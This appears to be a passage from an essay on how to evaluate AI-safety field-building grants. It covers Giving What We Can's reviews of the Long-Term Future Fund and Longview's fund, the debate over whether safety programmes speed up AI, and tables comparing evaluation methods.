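*Review of past grants*, written later by an outsider, looks at grants from the same family of funds. It highlights $100,000 that a company received in 2022 to make a video game about the difficulty of building an AI that lets people switch it off. Almost two years later, the reviewer could find no mention of the game online. This deserved an explanation, but a single striking case, whether a failure or a success, is weak evidence about the average grant.

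In 2023 Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, evaluated the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview Philanthropy's fund, now called the Emerging Challenges Fund, to decide whether to recommend them to donors. According to *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023), Longview gave the evaluators partial access to private information on all the fund's grants, and some or all of the reasoning behind six other grants or investigations. The evaluators saw only one grant that Longview had considered thoroughly but not funded.

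Townsend was impressed by Longview's network of advisers and by how carefully it considered the arguments against a grant. But the team lacked the expertise to judge one technical grant it examined in depth, and could conclude only that the reasoning seemed logical and fairly complete. For an older grant, the team could compare Longview's forecasts with public information, and the grantee had done at least as well as predicted. Longview didn't always make forecasts, and checked them only when it renewed a grant.

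Giving What We Can had conflicts of interest in evaluating the Longview fund. It had initiated the fund in 2022, asked Longview to manage it, and written the fund's public reports, which left out the drawbacks of the grants. It and Longview also belonged to the same legal entity. Townsend disclosed all this, and Giving What We Can gave up its role in the fund's communications partway through the evaluation.

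Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* also reports that time was short, with an average of about ten researcher-days per organisation, including planning and internal discussion. The team thought the Long-Term Future Fund attracted good applicants and had a sound basic process for choosing among them, but needed to respond faster and keep better records of its reasoning. The team recommended both funds and split its own catastrophic-risk money equally between them because it could not justify preferring either.

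The evaluation could have reached a negative conclusion, since Giving What We Can decided in the same round not to rely on the recommendations of Animal Charity Evaluators, a well-known organisation in its field. But Giving What We Can recommended the two catastrophic-risk funds partly because it knew of no clearly better option, and it had examined only those two. It mostly checked whether the funds made decisions sensibly, which is useful to a donor choosing between funds but is weak evidence that the grants made anyone safer.

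These judgments soon went out of date. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed re-evaluating both funds among Giving What We Can's next priorities, but both began to close in 2026 before Giving What We Can had done so. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the Long-Term Future Fund's managers had decided to step back, and that they thought donors had trusted them personally to spend the money well. EA Funds launched a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, in August 2026. Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated the new fund, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds*.

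Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* shows how hard it is to find funds to examine. The team approached eight candidates in 2026, and only Longview's fund for nuclear weapons policy was available and ready. The team plans a larger round in early 2027 that will include the Transformative AI Fund, and accepts that it may find none to recommend.

Some of the information a reviewer would need is also private. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains that Longview sends reports on its private funds, including one for frontier AI, directly to donors rather than publishing them. This lets it support work that would be difficult to discuss publicly, but outsiders can't check its reasoning. No outsider appears to have published a comparable review of the field-building grants by Coefficient Giving, which spends far more than either of the funds Giving What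 We Can examined.

### When getting the job counts as the benefit

Even with all these safeguards, an evaluation can miss the most important question, which is whether the people a program brings into the field do any good there. An independent evaluator might compare the winners and losers of a lottery for the ten-week course and find that the course brought more people into AI safety. If the charity counts each new job as a benefit, it will count this result as a success even if the new researchers achieve nothing or help companies build dangerous systems sooner.

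The standard can also affect survey evidence. OpenAI did well in the 2020 survey partly because the funder had already judged its employees' careers to be especially valuable.

Some readers of Bergal's article complained that field-building supplies AI companies with founders and staff. It may also speed up AI through research, because some safety research makes AI systems more useful, which helps companies sell them and pay for the next ones. Critics have compared the field to an environmental movement whose members take jobs at oil companies. People who work on safety inside AI companies might prefer a comparison with aviation, where the engineers who build aircraft also need to stop them from crashing.

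*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that people who advance AI for the sake of safety should meet a higher standard of proof. They often say that someone else would soon have done the same work, or that steady progress is safer than a sudden jump. The essay objects that these claims are vague and hard to check, that the harm comes later and is easy to miss, and that the few researchers who might rebut the claims have little time. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, although some of the claims may still be true; for example, a rival may really have been a month behind.

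One defender of field-building asked critics to count the benefits as broadly as the costs, and doubted that the movement had sped AI up very much or that the world would have used the extra time well if AI had advanced more slowly. Asya Bergal bases a favourable view on a general assessment of what groups working on catastrophic risks have done over the years. Bergal calls this a personal best guess, says that some people have argued against it, and does not address most of their arguments. Bergal also suggests that sceptics consider each kind of programme separately, since some could do good even if the field as a whole has done harm.

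Job records can help with part of this disagreement. Defenders of MATS estimate that for each alum working in capabilities, meaning work that makes AI more powerful, about 35 or about eight work in safety, depending on the estimate. If each safety job does the same amount of good, these careers do net harm only if each capabilities job does more than 35 times as much harm as a safety job does good, or more than eight times by the lower ratio. One participant in the debate thought one new safety researcher could probably offset about a hundred new capabilities researchers. Someone with that view would consider either ratio excellent, but someone who thinks many safety jobs also speed up AI would not.

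A programme can publish its results in a form that people on both sides of that argument can use, even if it can't settle the argument. Suppose 40 graduates of a fellowship find jobs. The funder counts every job as +1. A cautious reader counts a safety job as +1 and a capabilities job as −1. A critic counts a capabilities job as −5 and a job on a safety team inside an AI company as 0.

| Type of job | Graduates | Funder's total | Cautious reader's total | Critic's total |
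|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research outside AI companies | 24 | +24 | +24 | +24 |
| Safety teams at AI companies | 10 | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Capabilities work | 6 | +6 | −6 | −30 |
| All jobs | 40 | +40 | +28 | −6 |

Each column describes the same fellowship. If the fellowship published only the total of 40, neither the cautious reader nor the critic could work out their own answer. They would still have to guess the value of each type of job, and they would need to know how many people would have taken such jobs without the fellowship.

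The funder could also ask a panel of people with different views to write down, before the results are in, what would count as harm. The panel should include someone who thinks the field may have done net harm, because people who share the funder's outlook may not think of the most damaging possibilities. The panel might list a graduate's move to a capabilities team, or a company's use of a graduate's research mainly to improve a product. This can give the funder bad news about its goal, as happened to MacArthur when its evaluators checked whether treaties had survived.

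### The methods and the safeguards

The table describes how evaluators usually apply each method. A careful evaluator could apply many of these methods better, for instance by including rejected applicants in blindfolded interviews.

| Method | Are cases of failure included? | Are rival explanations tested? | Are the judges independent? | Is success defined in advance? | Could it detect harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
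| Contribution analysis | Only if the evaluator selects some | Yes, but often only a few | Partly, since the funder usually hires them | Seldom, since it starts from a known outcome | Yes, if the evaluator studies an unwelcome outcome |
| Outcome harvesting | No, failed attempts leave no record | Rarely | Only for the outcomes that outsiders check | No | Sometimes, if outsiders are asked about it |
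| Milestones and forecasts | Yes, as missed targets | No | Often not, since grantmakers may score their own forecasts | Yes | Only if a milestone covers it |
| Expert interviews and panels | Sometimes | Only if an expert raises them | Often not, in a small field | Rarely | Yes, if the experts include critics |
| Surveys of successful people | No | Weakly, through open questions | No, the funder chooses the sample | No | Barely |
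| Counts of career changes | Yes, if the programme traces everyone | Weakly, by asking participants | Usually not | Rarely | No, if every job counts as a gain |
| Comparison with similar non-participants | Yes | Yes, many at once | Yes, if outsiders analyse public records | Yes, if the evaluator publishes a plan first | Only if the evaluator measures it |
| Blindfolded interviews | Yes, if the sample includes them | Yes, through causes that people mention unprompted | Mostly, though the analyst knows the programme | Not necessarily | Yes, if the people harmed are in the sample |
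| Outside review of past grants | Yes, if it covers every grant | Rarely | More than most, but with less access | Rarely | Sometimes |
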